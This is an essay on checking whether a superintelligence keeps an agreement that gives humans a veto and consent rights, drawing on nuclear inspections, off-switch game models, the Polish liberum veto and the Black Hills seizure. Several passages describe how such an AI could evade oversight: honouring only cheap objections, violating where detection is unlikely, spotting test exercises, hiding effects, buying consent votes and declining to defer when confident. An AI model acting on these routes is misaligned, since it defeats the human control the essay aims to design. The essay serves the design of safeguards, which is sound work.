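North Korea's dispute with nuclear inspectors shows that routine compliance can reveal little about whether a party will honour a clause that has never been used. North Korea allowed routine inspections from 1992. When the figures didn't match, the agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency invoked a clause that allows special inspections, which the International Peace Institute (2010) describes as unused until then. North Korea refused again, and in March, eleven months after the inspection agreement took effect, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation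 Treaty.

### What a clean record can show

Once people start using a right, they can count. Suppose the superintelligence violates the veto with the same probability *p* each time. The chance of seeing no violation in *n* uses is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has come to harm. With more than about thirty cases, the result is close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that shortcut to surgeons, some of whom claimed that nobody had died in their series of operations.

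| Uses without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The row for 30 uses shows that if the superintelligence violated the veto more than 9.5% of the time, there would be less than a one in twenty chance of seeing 30 uses without a violation. The true rate might be zero. The top row shows the problem of the unused right, since with no uses every violation rate fits the record equally well.

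A short record of compliance can rule out only frequent violations. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%. Seven honoured vetoes would support a similarly weak conclusion about how often a superintelligence overrides vetoes.

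If people use the veto once a year, they need three centuries to reach 300 uses. Even a clean record of that length would only bound the violation rate at 1%, and a superintelligence with that rate would have a 95% chance of committing at least one violation in the next 300 uses. If a single violation could be catastrophic, people would want a much lower bound, and a bound of one in a thousand would require about 3,000 clean uses.

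All of this assumes that the cases are alike and independent. That is roughly reasonable for patients, whose complications usually have little to do with one another, but not for a superintelligence, because the same policy might determine its response to every objection. If the superintelligence is a group of AIs, the members might be copies of one another. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar AI systems as a risk and note that software is easy to duplicate. Three hundred objections handled by identical copies could be closer to one observation than to three hundred. The superintelligence might also modify itself, and then part of the record would describe a system that no longer exists.

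### Cheap objections and expensive ones

The assumption fails most badly if the superintelligence chooses which objections to honour. Suppose, for illustration, that honouring an objection means giving up something it values at *c*, and ignoring one means losing people's continued cooperation, which it values at *V*. The superintelligence then honours an objection whenever *c* is at most *V*.

After a thousand honoured objections, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.3%. But if the most the superintelligence lost by honouring any of them was 5, people can conclude only that *V* is at least 5. They can't tell whether it would honour an objection that would make it lose 500. If *V* is 50, it is certain to ignore that objection.

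Even with prior beliefs about *V*, people learn no more from the thousand cases than from the first. Suppose they begin by thinking that *V* is equally likely to be 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which gives a one in four chance that the superintelligence would give up 500 to honour an objection. The first time it gives up 5 to honour one, they can rule out a *V* of 1, and the chance rises to one in three. The other 999 cases don't change it. A superintelligence that keeps its word on principle, whatever it has to give up, would produce the same record.

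Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made a similar objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, arguing that most treaties ask states to do little that they would not have done anyway. They were responding to other scholars' findings that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and that most lapses come from vague wording, limited capacity or events beyond a state's control. They gave the analogy of a school district that cuts its orchestra's rehearsals by three-quarters. Its players still make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that made no cuts, probably because the orchestra has switched to easier music.

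They supported the point with a formal model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side punishes cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and beyond a cut of about 37% even permanent punishment would not sustain the treaty. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but people would have to worry about the same general pattern with a superintelligence, because its good behaviour under undemanding terms would be weak evidence of how it would behave under demanding ones.

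North Korea's response to the inspectors fits the pattern too. A United Nations document on the dispute records that the government agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but would not open the two sites. Talking carried little risk, while a visit might have exposed hidden plutonium. The government may have refused for other reasons, such as military secrecy, so the case illustrates how a party might follow a procedure only until it has too much to lose, but does not prove that North Korea did so.

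People could partly correct for this by estimating how much the superintelligence gave up each time it honoured an objection, and giving the most weight to the cases where it gave up the most. For instance, they might work out how much power the belt would have produced. But they would be guessing at how badly the superintelligence wanted the power, and it would have an incentive to exaggerate how much even small concessions mattered to it.

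If people would notice a violation only with probability *d*, the superintelligence's expected loss from committing one is *dV* rather than *V*. With *V* at 100 and a one in ten chance of discovery, it would ignore any objection if honouring it meant giving up more than 10. People could therefore infer little about its conduct on the far side of the Moon from a perfect record on works they can see through a telescope.

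### Test exercises

People could also object to some projects as a test. They might choose one project in fifty by lot, veto it, and lift the veto a month later. Choosing by lot would keep the superintelligence from preparing only for the objections it expected.

Exercises of this kind would give people some evidence where they would otherwise have none. They would also expose faults not caused by bad faith. For example, an objection might never reach the machines doing the work, the machines might need three weeks to stop safely, or two human organisations might each believe that the other was responsible for objecting. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised had lapses of this sort in mind, and it would be better to find them during an exercise than during a real dispute.

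Research from 2025 and 2026 showed that present-day models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it. This matters less here than in a laboratory, because an exercise with a binding veto actually stops the work. But the superintelligence could recognise that people would soon lift the veto. It would then know that obeying meant a month's delay, and its obedience would show only that *V* is worth at least that much delay.

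To learn how an objection that causes a loss of 500 would be treated, people would have to make one in earnest. This could harm them too. If they chose a project to block by lot and drew a new vaccine factory, some people might die as a result. A superintelligence might also conclude that people who block projects at random are poor partners, and value cooperation with them less. And people could not rehearse some of the most important cases, such as a dispute over the whole surface of the Earth.

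A sensible programme would probably use frequent, small exercises to find ordinary faults, and treat real disputes as the main evidence about *V*. Each time the superintelligence gave up more to honour an objection than it had before, the known minimum for *V* would rise. People still could not tell how far the true value was above that minimum, and a patient superintelligence could give way in every dispute before the one it cared about.

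### Finding what nobody submitted

Exercises cannot test a project that people have never heard of. To find one, people have to look beyond the procedure at the state of the world, as the case of Iraq's nuclear programme shows. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) is an account by a former member of the inspection team. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq also had a secret programme to enrich uranium.

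The first inspectors after the war found buildings stripped of equipment, signs of burned records, and debris brought from elsewhere to hide what had gone on there. The best clue came from a second site, Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers. The site had drawn far more electricity than that work needed. Reconnaissance photographs later showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. Iraq eventually declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported to the agency, so a closer reading of its earlier declarations would not have revealed the uranium.

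The human side of an agreement would be in the same position. To detect projects that the superintelligence had never submitted, people would have to measure the brightness of the sky, the climate and the radio spectrum, and check whether the plans they had seen could explain the measurements. So people have to monitor outcomes to check that the procedural terms are being followed.

People also depend on the procedure to interpret what they measure. Suppose the sky becomes 2% brighter, and the plans that people let through account for a 1% increase. The superintelligence then has to explain the rest. If it had no duty to submit plans, people would have no list of works to compare with the change, and might spend years wondering if the cause was natural. Submitted plans would also give them some idea of how bright the sky will be next year, which measuring this year's sky cannot do.

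This method has limits. A superintelligence could keep its effects smaller than the natural variation in whatever people measure, or work on Mars, where nothing might reach human instruments until the project was finished. The inspectors in Iraq also had advantages that people might lack. Governments gave them intelligence, the UN Security Council could threaten further sanctions, and the Iraqis made mistakes. When inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp, the Iraqis tried to move the equipment out through a back exit on nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, but they left some of it uncovered and several vehicles stalled. People could not count on a superintelligence to be so careless. The historical record also makes inspection look more effective than it was, because it omits the concealed programmes that inspectors never found.

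### What people can see of an outcome clause

Outcome clauses are easier to check from day to day. People can read the meter to see whether the promised energy is arriving, without having to object to anything. They also know whether they still hold their land, but they cannot see how long either will continue.

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and related plants at Nyongbyon in return for new power reactors. This was a promise about a state of affairs, and IAEA inspectors successfully monitored it for eight years with seals, cameras and a continuous presence at the site. On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced that it would lift the freeze, citing the suspension of American oil deliveries. It began cutting the seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on the 27th, fifteen days after the announcement. That October, the United States had also announced that North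 Korea had admitted to a separate uranium enrichment programme, which the inspectors could not have discovered by watching the frozen plants.

A clean record so far cannot reassure people that the survival clause will be honoured, because it is the only record they could ever observe. If humanity had not survived, nobody would be there to check. The arithmetic for counting violations therefore gives no reassurance about this clause.

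The cost threshold also applies to outcome clauses. The superintelligence might leave people the surface of the Earth for a century because it has no use for the land yet. It would then give up almost nothing by keeping the clause, so a hundred peaceful years would establish only a very low minimum for *V*. A veto at least gives people a chance to see the superintelligence give up something it appears to want.

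## The human veto

To stop the belt of solar collectors, people have to learn of the plan, have time to understand it, and object. Then the work has to stop, and they have to be able to confirm that it has. The veto fails if any of these steps fails, and people depend on the superintelligence for most of them.

### From notice to proof

Under a veto, a project goes ahead unless someone objects, so people can't stop a project they haven't heard about. A notice for the belt would need to give its size, orbit, brightness from the ground and construction start date. A complete engineering description might be too long for all the world's astronomers to read between them, and in a summary the superintelligence would choose what to leave out. The drafters could require both, and add that the superintelligence may build only what the summary describes. Building anything the summary omitted would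 then be a breach, even if the full description included it.

Some research on shutting down AI systems treats keeping people informed as a separate duty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises a 2023 proposal by Carey and Everitt that an AI should shut down on request, keep a human informed enough to make the request when it would help, and ensure that the shutdown itself does no harm. If an AI always obeyed but never told anyone what it was doing, people wouldn't know when to object.

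People also need time to study each notice. A longer notice period would not help if the superintelligence kept submitting more proposals than people could read, so the agreement could cap the number of open proposals at what people can review. The superintelligence would then have a reason to submit its most important projects first and explain them clearly, since a confusing notice would take longer to review and delay the next one.

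An objection is a message sent through a channel that the superintelligence does not run. The drafters have to decide whether objectors must give reasons. Reasons would help the superintelligence revise its plan, but if a bad reason made an objection invalid, someone would have to judge the reasons, and every veto could turn into a lawsuit. The drafters also need a rule about resubmission. Suppose people catch a harmful plan 95% of the time. If the superintelligence may submit a slightly different version each month, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An objection could block similar plans for ten years, but people would have to decide what counts as similar.

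Stopping a project can be dangerous. A half-built orbital belt might shed parts into other orbits. If the superintelligence were cooling the Earth by keeping reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, a sudden stop would bring the warming back quickly. Each notice should therefore include a plan for stopping safely at every stage and the date after which nobody can undo the work. The period for objections must end well before that date. People also cannot assume that the superintelligence will obey, given reports in 2026 that frontier models did not reliably stay within their authorised scope.

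To confirm the halt, people would want to inspect the factories that make the collectors as well as watch the orbit. Otherwise the superintelligence could stockpile parts during the halt and finish the belt in a week if people withdrew their objection.

### Who could hold the veto

The example agreement gives the veto to "humans" without specifying which ones.

| Who can object | Advantage | Cost |
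|---|---|---|
| Any single person | Nobody has to persuade anyone else first | Almost nothing would ever go ahead |
| Any national government | Governments already exist and can hire experts | Each can hold a project hostage to win something unrelated |
| A world assembly, by majority | One body answers for everyone | A minority that suffers most of the harm can lose the vote |
| A referendum | Everyone takes part | Each vote takes months, and few voters can study the plans |
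| A small panel of experts | It can act within hours | Everyone else has to trust a few people, whom others may pressure |
| A jury drawn by lot | Nobody knows in advance who will decide | The jurors start with little knowledge |

When one objection is enough to block a project, even rare mistakes can block most good projects. Suppose each of eight billion people independently has a one in a billion chance of objecting to a good project by mistake. The chance that nobody objects is then about 0.03%. The problem is less extreme in an assembly of 200, but if each member independently has a 1% chance of objecting by mistake, the assembly will still block about 87% of good projects.

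If ten members must object to block a project, the chance of blocking a good one by mistake falls below one in ten thousand. But a dangerous project would go ahead if only nine members understood the danger. An expert panel could block projects whose dangers few people understand, and the assembly could overrule the panel within a month. I think this would be better than any single row of the table, although the panel would be exposed to pressure during that month.

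### When an AI would want to accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The paper suggests that, at the extreme, the human could represent all of humanity and the robot all AI systems together.

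A human who never errs lets the action go ahead when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero, written E[max(*U*, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait must choose between acting and doing nothing on its present beliefs, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). By deferring to the human, it gains

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

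The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that *U*, the action's value to the human, could be either positive or negative. The robot benefits from the off switch because the human's decision reveals whether the action is a good idea.

Suppose a superintelligence wanted only what was good for people, and thought the belt had a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to them and a 0.4 probability of being worth −8. Building it without asking would have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If people never erred, they would stop the belt exactly when it was bad, so deferring to them would have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The superintelligence would gain 3.2 by accepting the veto.

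Now suppose people give the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the belt is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 8 × *e* = 6 − 9.2*e*

Deferring is worth more than the 2.8 from simply building the belt only while *e* is below about 0.35. At *e* = 0.5, people's decisions are no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 1.4, half as much as building. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

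Under a veto, the two kinds of error have very different effects. Let *f* be the rate at which people block a good belt and *m* the rate at which they fail to object to a bad one. Deferring to them is then worth 6(1 − *f*) − 3.2*m*. If people never block a good belt, deferring is worth at least 2.8, the value of ignoring them, even if they miss every bad one. But if they catch every bad belt and block more than about 53% of the good ones, the superintelligence would do better to ignore them. People who never read the notices block nothing, so, leaving aside the delay, a helpful AI loses nothing by accepting their veto. Its acceptance would therefore be poor evidence that the veto protects anyone.

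### Certainty removes the incentive

The gain from deferring shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −8, and only the probability that the belt is good changes.

| Probability that the belt is good | Worth of building without asking | Worth of deferring to people who never err | Error rate *e* at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
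| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the AI gains nothing by asking, and it does slightly better by not asking if people might make even one mistake in a million. This is true even if the AI is wrong to be certain, because its incentive depends on what it believes.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) found a similarly low threshold in an example about an assistant booking a hotel. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking. An answer could be misleading because the assistant mishears it, or because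 the owner lies or deceives herself about what she wants.

Neth also distinguished deferring from listening. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would value binding itself to her answer at slightly less than 40. It would value hearing her answer and then deciding for itself at exactly 40, because it would book the hotel whatever she said. An AI of this kind would be willing to consult people but not to let them decide. So a superintelligence that held many public hearings about the belt might still refuse to accept a veto over it.

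Designers might try to keep the AI uncertain about what the human wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled a human with limited judgement and still found that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain in this way. But uncertainty also makes an AI less useful. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too sure has little incentive to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too unsure keeps waiting for the human and gets little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging because a superintelligence would have very many.

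It would also be hard to keep a superintelligence uncertain about something it could find out. The essay *Updated deference*, published on LessWrong, argues that an AI unsure of its proper goal could usually do better by studying people until it had learned all it could, and would then have no further reason to defer. An AI that foresaw this might avoid shutdown from the start so it could finish learning and then act. *Updated deference is not a strong argument*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, disputes how much this counts against using uncertainty to align AI, but allows that the approach may have other problems. If the AI had learned what people want, its refusal to defer would do less harm. People would need the veto most if the AI had learned the wrong lesson, because it would be just as confident.

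### When the AI knows more than people do

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI may do better by not asking the human, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In one example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code suits. Neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

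| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a person with the old version should refuse, since the average in that row is −1, and a person with the new version should agree, since the average there is +2. The average over all four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. People do better if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which shows them which kind of code it has. Only a person with the new version still agrees when asked, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

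More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. A superintelligence would probably come close to the second condition. It would know more than people about orbits, climate and engineering, and their main remaining advantage might be knowing what they want. If it could work that out too, the result implies that it could make every decision alone and leave people no worse off by the model's measure.

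In this model, more communication never leaves the AI and the person worse off if both make the best use of it, but it does not always lead the AI to defer more. If the AI could give people all its information, it could always defer to them, which is a strong argument for good notices. But people could never absorb everything a superintelligence knows, and Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which letting the AI send a few more messages makes it defer less. Giving people better information can also make the AI defer less. In a variant of the file example, the AI always asks a person who knows only roughly which version the computer runs, but sometimes does not ask one who knows exactly. It is unclear how common such cases are outside the model.

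I think these results weaken the case for a veto as a way to get better decisions, but mostly don't affect the case for it as a form of self-government. Garber and colleagues acknowledged that the payoff in their model may not capture everything people want. People who want to decide for themselves how their sky looks will value a belt less if nobody asks them about it, even if they would have approved it.

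All these models also assume that the AI is trying to serve people, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls achieving this a difficult open problem. A superintelligence that bargains with humanity would have its own aims. It might want the belt for its power even if it knew for certain that people would hate it. The off-switch game gives such an AI no reason to accept a veto, so its reason would have to be what it would lose by breaking its word.

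### An AI that cares about people but not about their veto

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a preprint from August 2026, argues that a superintelligence could protect human welfare without protecting people's power to overrule it. He considers an AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in anyone correcting it. If the goal is human welfare, removing humans would defeat it. But the AI would still see the veto as a risk, because someone might use it to interrupt the AI's good work. It could therefore prefer that people never use the veto, while sincerely wanting them to live long and happy lives.

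Clark makes an exception for an AI that values correction. Such an AI might be unsure of its goal, as in the off-switch game, or sure of its goal but expect to make mistakes in pursuing it. If it thinks people would catch some of those mistakes, a working veto helps it get what it wants. This protection weakens as the AI becomes more competent, and a superintelligence might expect people to catch very few of its mistakes.

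Clark makes another exception for goals based on a theory of welfare that includes self-government. Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities that a good life requires includes control over one's environment, and Pettit holds that being subject to unchecked power is itself an injury. An AI that accepted such a theory could not treat an empty veto as harmless, because losing control would make everyone worse off. Clark doubts that trained AI systems would end up with such goals, since designers tend to train on what they can measure, and self-government is hard to measure. He also recommends giving the veto to more people, which counts against the small panel of experts.

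The argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its size. Clark accepts that an AI would do best to comply wherever people have little reason to intervene, and that researchers disagree about whether real systems hold their goals in the settled way he describes. Still, the argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a kind superintelligence would automatically protect the veto.

### Deadlock and the Polish veto

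From the middle of the seventeenth century to the late eighteenth, any member of the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end its session and cancel everything the session had passed by calling out that he did not allow it. The rule, called the *liberum veto* or free veto, followed from the idea that all noblemen were equal, so every measure needed their unanimous agreement. It also limited the king's power. Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Upytė, usually gets the credit for using it first, in 1652, during a Cossack uprising. Some historians have suspected that he was acting for a magnate, but nobody has found evidence of it.

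In the eighteenth century foreign powers broke up sessions of the Sejm, the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, by bribing a single deputy to use his veto. Many historians regard the veto as a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline, though the Commonwealth also had stronger neighbours and quarrelling magnates. The Sejm could abolish the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791 only because it met as a confederation, a special kind of session that decided by majority. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the neighbouring powers had divided up the whole country.

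A human veto over a superintelligence's projects would leave people free to run their own affairs, whereas the Polish veto stopped a country from governing itself. Deadlock over the belt would leave the sky dark, which is what the objectors want. Deadlock would do more damage if people needed the project, for example to cool a dangerously warm Earth. It would also give even a helpful superintelligence a reason to stop deferring. In the assembly where any one of 200 members can object, people block 87% of good projects by mistake, well above the 53% at which deferring stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

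Defenders of a veto can reply that the Polish one was unusually broad, and that drafters can make theirs narrower. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly replaces the shutdown button that must always work with a request that the AI must honour in specified circumstances, since different circumstances may call for different behaviour. It also drops the usual rule that an AI must not cause its own shutdown, because an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could mark the projects on its list that people have most reason to object to.

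The example agreement already limits the veto to works that alter the climate or the sky. The drafters could narrow it further to works that nobody can undo, because people can complain about reversible ones later. According to Neth, a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the change is permanent, which is a reason to keep at least these works under the veto. His example, borrowed from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange forever. The drafters could also let an objection lapse after a year unless more people renew it. This would prevent permanent deadlock, but a superintelligence that can wait for centuries would lose very little.

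Every limit also gives the two sides more to argue about, since someone has to decide whether a project alters the sky or whether anyone could undo it. Even so, the Polish case seems to me mainly an argument against letting one person stop everything, and a much weaker one against a veto that needs several objectors and covers only a few kinds of work.

### What a halt shows, and what disuse leaves open

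People can see when work halts, even if they cannot be sure why. An unused veto is harder to interpret. People may have stopped objecting because the superintelligence proposes only things they like, or because they have lost the ability or the will to object, and an observer would count no objections in either case. Clark argues that the difference lies in whose reasons keep people from objecting. The veto still works if people understand the project and are content with it, but if the superintelligence has arranged for them not to object, they have lost their influence even though the clause is still in the agreement.

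People could learn a little more from an unused veto by recording how they decided not to object. Whoever holds the veto could vote on every notice and publish the result, along with the arguments on both sides and any changes the superintelligence made in response. Close votes and revised plans would suggest that people still had some influence. Unanimous votes on plans that never changed would be a reason to investigate, though the plans might simply be good. The votes would also show which notices nobody had read. They could not show whether the superintelligence had shaped the voters' opinions beforehand, and voting on every notice would use up much of the time saved by treating silence as permission.

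## Consent requirements

Under a consent requirement, silence counts as refusal, so people are not harmed if they receive more proposals than they can read. Consent also leaves evidence that can be counted, such as signatures or votes, although the count does not show why people agreed.

The example agreement requires human consent to change any term. Suppose the superintelligence proposes to halve the human energy supply in return for a treatment that gives everyone twenty more healthy years. This might be a good bargain, but the one-line clause does not specify what would count as humanity's consent.

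### The parts of a consent rule

The drafters must decide whose agreement counts. If they choose the world's governments, the superintelligence needs to win over fewer than two hundred leaders, and it could please some of them with favours that have nothing to do with energy. If they choose every adult, it has to win over billions, but those who would suffer most, such as people in very cold countries, could be outvoted. A separate count for the worst-affected people would protect them, but someone would first have to decide who they are.

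A person asked to consent to a change needs to know what the change would do and what will happen if they refuse. For example, an offer of treatment in exchange for consent looks much worse if the superintelligence would have supplied the treatment anyway.

A consent rule can require a share of everyone or of those who respond. If three-quarters of all adults must agree and 30% never respond, a proposal fails even when everyone else supports it. Three-quarters of the world's adults is more than four billion people, while about 640 million voted in the largest election ever held, India's 2024 general election. Requiring that many people to agree would make the terms almost impossible to change. That suits people who are happy with the terms, but it would also block an increase in the energy supply if a growing population needed more.

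Patients in a medical trial can usually withdraw whenever they like. If people could withdraw their consent to a smaller electricity supply for humans as freely, the superintelligence might hesitate to rebuild its power stations around the change, since people could change their minds the next week. The drafters could instead let consent expire after twenty years, with the old supply returning unless people renew the change. An expiry date wouldn't help with changes that nobody can undo, so for those the drafters might require a larger share of people to consent.

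Children and future people cannot consent for themselves. Parents usually consent for their children, but parents who want the treatment have a personal interest in agreeing. Trustees could speak for people not yet born, but nobody could check whether they had judged those people's wishes correctly. The expiry date also helps here because each generation can refuse, although people who grew up with half the energy might not miss the rest.

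### Free, prior and informed consent

The best-known legal standard for consent between a weaker people and a stronger power is free, prior and informed consent. It appears in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2007. Consent is free if nobody coerced or manipulated the people who gave it, prior if they gave it before the decision, and informed if they knew what they were agreeing to.

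The Declaration is not a binding treaty, and its consent requirements vary in strength. It rules out relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent. For laws that affect them and projects on their land, it directs states to consult them in order to obtain consent. Many governments read this as a duty to seek consent, but not to obtain it before proceeding.

A dispute in the Ecuadorian Amazon shows how the standard can fail. In 1996 Ecuador signed a contract that let an oil company explore the land of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku without consulting them. The company later tried to win their agreement with offers of money and medical care, and its crews planted explosives for seismic surveys while the community still objected. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had violated the community's right to consultation. The judgment came sixteen years after the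 contract, and the case depended on a court whose authority Ecuador had accepted.

### Taking without consent, and paying for it

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) classifies legal entitlements by what someone must do to acquire them. Under a property rule, a buyer must pay a price the holder accepts, and the holder can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a price set by a court or another outsider, even if the holder would have demanded more. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it. One house can come under all three. A neighbour needs the owner's agreement to buy it, the government can take it for a road and pay compensation, and nobody can buy it from the owner while he is drunk.

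A consent clause is a property rule, which means that people can stop a change by refusing it. The superintelligence can offer people the treatment in exchange for halving the energy supply, as long as they can refuse. If it halved the supply first and then gave them the treatment as compensation, it would be applying a liability rule, even if the treatment was worth more than the energy.

Liability rules can be justified in some cases. If the superintelligence needed a particular valley to build something that would save millions of lives, a single landowner could do great harm by holding out for an enormous price. Any consent rule that requires less than unanimity is already a similar compromise, because the minority lose their energy whether they agree or not. Under the bare clause, they might not even be compensated.

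The superintelligence might also buy the required share of votes for very little, using a trick from economic models of vote-buying. Suppose the change makes each person 10 worse off, in some common unit, and three-quarters must agree. The superintelligence promises 11 to anyone whose yes turns out to be decisive, and 0.01 to anyone else who says yes. Saying yes is then best for each voter, whatever the others do, because a decisive voter receives 11 for a loss of 10 and any other voter gains 0.01. If they all say yes, nobody's vote is decisive, so each of them loses 10 and receives only 0.01.

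The agreement could prevent this by requiring equal compensation for everyone, however they voted, and by keeping the ballot secret. Offers to billions of people would also be hard to hide.

The superintelligence would have the strongest incentive to bargain for the consent clause itself, offering people something in exchange for permission never to ask again. The drafters could make the clause inalienable. This would stop people from trading it away carelessly, but it would also stop them from giving it up after long and careful thought.

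All of these rules need an enforcer. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, Taney owns a cabbage patch, and Marshall, who is bigger and wants a cabbage, will take one unless the state intervenes. The United States government twice took what it wanted without consent, despite treaties that explicitly required it.

### The Black Hills

The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the first story in its 1980 judgment in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which followed a war over settlers' incursions, the United States set apart the Great Sioux Reservation for the Sioux, including the Black Hills of present-day South Dakota. Article XII gave women no say and made any later treaty giving up shared land invalid unless at least three-fourths of the adult men signed it.

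In 1874 an army expedition led by George Custer confirmed gold in the hills. The army at first tried to keep prospectors out, but in November 1875 President Grant decided that it should stop, and his officials were to keep the decision confidential.

The government had also tried to buy the land that year. It offered $6 million, or $400,000 a year in rent, but the Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million. The talks broke down, which is an acceptable outcome under a property rule.

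The government then ordered Sioux hunters back to the reservation by the end of January 1876, although the treaty allowed them to hunt where they were and the severe winter made the journey impossible. The army went to war against those who stayed out. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Big Horn in June, but those who later surrendered had to give the army their weapons and horses, and came to depend on government rations to survive.

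In August Congress declared that it would stop funding the rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. A commission presented a finished text only to chiefs and leading men. About 10% of the adult men signed, far below the required 75%. Congress enacted the terms anyway in February 1877 and removed about 7.5 million acres from the reservation, according to a later court opinion on FindLaw.

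By the modern standard this consent was neither free nor prior, since hunger forced it and the miners were already there. The 1868 treaty had promised the Sioux rations for only four years, so after 1872 Congress could threaten to withhold food without breaking the treaty's terms on rations. The fixed energy supply in the example agreement could protect people from similar pressure, but only if it lasts as long as the consent clause does. A proposal to halve the supply deserves particular suspicion, because people with less energy in reserve would find it harder to refuse the next proposal.

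The signatures fell far short of the number required, but the Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920. The Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942, calling their claim a moral one. They tried again before a new commission, lost in 1954, and got the case reopened in 1958. Congress had to pass another law in 1978 to let a court reconsider the claim. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus interest from that year.

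The Sioux have refused the money, which was worth more than $1 billion by 2018. They want the land, and many think accepting payment would mean agreeing to a sale they never made. In June 2026, all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted to develop legislation that would return federal land in the Black Hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*).

The award paid the Sioux for the land but did not address the missing signatures. The courts asked whether Congress had tried in good faith to give the Sioux the land's full value. If Congress had paid $17.1 million in 1877, it would presumably have passed that test and owed nothing more, even with the same few signatures. Although the treaty had promised a property rule, which requires the owner's consent, the courts a century later enforced a liability rule, which requires only compensation.

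### A clause that Congress could set aside

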